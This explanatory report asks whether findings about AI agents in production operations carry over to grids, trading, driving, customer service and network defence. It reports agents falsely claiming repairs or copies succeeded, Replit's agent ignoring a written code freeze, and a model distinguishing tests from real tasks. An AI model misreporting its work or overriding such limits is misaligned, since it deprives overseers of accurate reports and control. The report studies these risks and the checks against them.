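Stock exchanges can stop everyone from trading, a safe fallback that most online services lack. In the United States, if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% before 3:25 p.m., all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% before then stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

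A halt gives people time to check whether a fall in prices has a real cause, but it doesn't reverse anyone's losses, and investors who urgently need to sell have to wait. It can also speed up a fall if investors rush to sell before the halt begins. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016. They ended trading early on two of the first four days, and China then suspended them.

Today's market-wide rule would probably not have stopped Knight. Its purchases and sales were similar in size and involved only 154 stocks, so they had little effect on the whole market. Limits on individual stocks, or on one firm's positions, are better suited to such a failure. Similarly, a company that stops its agents only when its total error rate rises may not notice an agent that is damaging one small service.

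### Eight domains compared

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much difficulty each feature causes for an agent.

| Domain | Hidden state | Lasting state | Irreversible harm | Limits of rehearsal | Speed of harm | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production operations | High: different faults can produce the same telemetry | High: queues, caches and records change what an action does | Medium: backups protect much of the data | High: no test copy has the same traffic and history | Seconds to hours: deletions are fast, corruption can be slow | The company and its customers |
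| Power grids | Medium: physical laws expose many bad readings | Medium: lines stay hot and generators adjust slowly | Medium: operators can reverse switching but not equipment damage | Medium: simulators model the physics but not every equipment failure | Seconds to minutes: overloaded lines disconnect | Everyone who depends on the supply |
| Data-centre cooling | Low: many sensors measure a fairly simple process | Low: a room that has cooled behaves as before | Low: the ordinary controller can take over before damage occurs | Low: operators can test advice before giving up control | Minutes: rooms warm slowly | Mainly the data centre's owner |
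| Driving | Medium: obstacles hide some of the road | Low: most surroundings change within a minute | High: injuries can be permanent | High: models of other people's behaviour may be wrong | Seconds: cars move fast | Passengers and other road users |
| Repository coding | Low: the agent can read all the code | Low: version control restores earlier versions | Low: users are unaffected before release | Low: tests can run repeatedly on the same code | None before release: the copy is isolated | The developer, who loses time |
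| Customer service and computer use | Medium: users may leave out facts | Medium: earlier orders and messages limit later choices | Medium: refunds work, but sent data stays sent | Medium: databases are easier to copy than users | Seconds to days: a wrong record may go unnoticed | The customer or user |
| Network defence | High: intruders hide | High: intruders leave ways to return | High: nobody can recall stolen data | High: real intruders adapt | Seconds to months: theft can be fast or slow | The organisation and the people whose data it holds |
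| Trading | Medium: other traders' plans are private | High: every trade changes positions and prices | High: an offsetting trade leaves the loss | High: recorded prices don't react | Milliseconds to minutes: programs trade very fast | The firm and other traders |

Network defence is the most similar to production operations, and repository coding and cooling are the least similar. If these features are what make the work hard, results from production operations should apply best to network defence. Nobody seems to have tested that prediction directly.

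### Whether production operations are a good test domain

Researchers who want to know how agents behave on live systems in general could start with production operations, because incidents there are frequent and recorded in detail. A company might have 20 incidents a month, while a large blackout may not recur for decades. The records include telemetry, commands and engineers' messages. A program can measure recovery by counting successful requests, without relying on human judgement. Test environments can run the same software as production, so researchers don't have to simulate everything.

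These advantages are greatest for ordinary incidents. Permanent losses are rare, so they are as hard to study here as elsewhere. Test results are also only a reliable guide if an agent behaves the same way during a test as it does at work. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real task, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. They removed stylistic cues from their instructions for this reason.

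Companies keep most of the best incident records private and rarely publish incidents in full, so outsiders can't check results such as Google's nightly evaluations. Public tests mostly use demonstration applications or open-source software instead, and an agent that does well on them may still do badly on a company's own systems.

Production systems also often have unusually good backups. PocketOS recovered its records, but a backup can't undo a pedestrian's injury or the exposure of a company's secrets.

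Site reliability agents also have unusually skilled supervisors. An engineer can read a dry run and see that the agent is about to change the wrong database, while a customer who asks an agent to change a flight usually can't inspect the airline's records. Approval rules that work for engineers may therefore protect customers much less.

Finally, most of the harm is financial, so a team can budget for downtime and calculate when an agent should ask for permission. That calculation is much harder to defend when the loss is somebody's health. Some production systems support hospitals or emergency services, but the published tests use shops, social networks and office software.

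Mistakes are easier to tolerate in production operations than in most other domains, because backups and skilled supervisors are available and the losses are usually financial. An agent's failures in operations should therefore be a better guide to how it will do elsewhere than its successes. If agents can't tell whether they have repaired a database, an airline has good reason to doubt their reports about bookings. Restarting servers safely, however, is little evidence that they can operate a power grid. There are exceptions, since an agent that fails at diagnosis may still do well in a cooling plant, where sensors measure nearly everything it needs to know.

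### Evidence that findings carry over

The existing evidence is indirect, and some of it is discouraging. Results don't carry over well even within production operations, where Stratus did much worse on new kinds of failure than on problems from older benchmarks.

Earlier research on software tasks found that agents' success depends mainly on how long a task takes a person. *OSWorld 2.0* found a weaker relationship in computer use and concludes that the software trend transfers only partially. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take less than half an hour. Only 11% of the short tasks were easy for agents. A person can close a pop-up that moves around the screen in a moment, but an agent working from occasional screenshots keeps clicking where the pop-up used to be.

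Model rankings partly carry over from one kind of task to another. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 finished in that order on Fu and colleagues' repair tasks, and Snorkel AI lists the same order for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific computing. But Opus 5.5 leads Astra on Senior SWE-bench, and Astra is behind both other models on LibraryDesignBench. Three models can finish in only six orders, so one match could easily be chance.

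An agent's own report is weak evidence of success, and this is the finding most likely to apply in other fields. Agents have made false reports about database repairs, file copies and everyday app tasks, and computer-use agents have submitted forms without checking them. Using a separate program to check the result also works in many fields, because it can inspect a booking as easily as a server. But the rate of false reports varies with the model and the task, so a bank can't assume that the rate measured in incident repair applies to its own agents.

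Limits that software enforces should also carry over from one domain to another. Replit's agent ignored a written freeze, and Knight had a position limit that no program enforced. In each case, a control that blocked the action would have prevented most of the harm, whether or not the agent or the staff understood the situation. Each domain still needs its own limits, such as a capacity check for a traffic drain or a cap on positions for a trading firm.

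Methods for undoing an agent's changes may be the most useful thing site reliability engineering can offer other fields, because other research has paid them less attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that the field concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it. If such an agent saves a wrong bank account number in March, whoever corrects it in June also has to find the payments it affected. Database engineers have long handled similar problems with logs and compensating actions.

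The advice to restore service before finding the cause applies much less well to other fields. A network defender who restores machines too early may alert the intruder. In trading, Knight Capital's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers.

To test whether rates of false reports carry over from one domain to another, researchers could measure how often each of ten models falsely reports a successful repair, use those rates to predict which will make the most false reports in customer service, and then run the customer-service test. If the predictions were no better than chance, a company would have to measure false reports separately in each domain.
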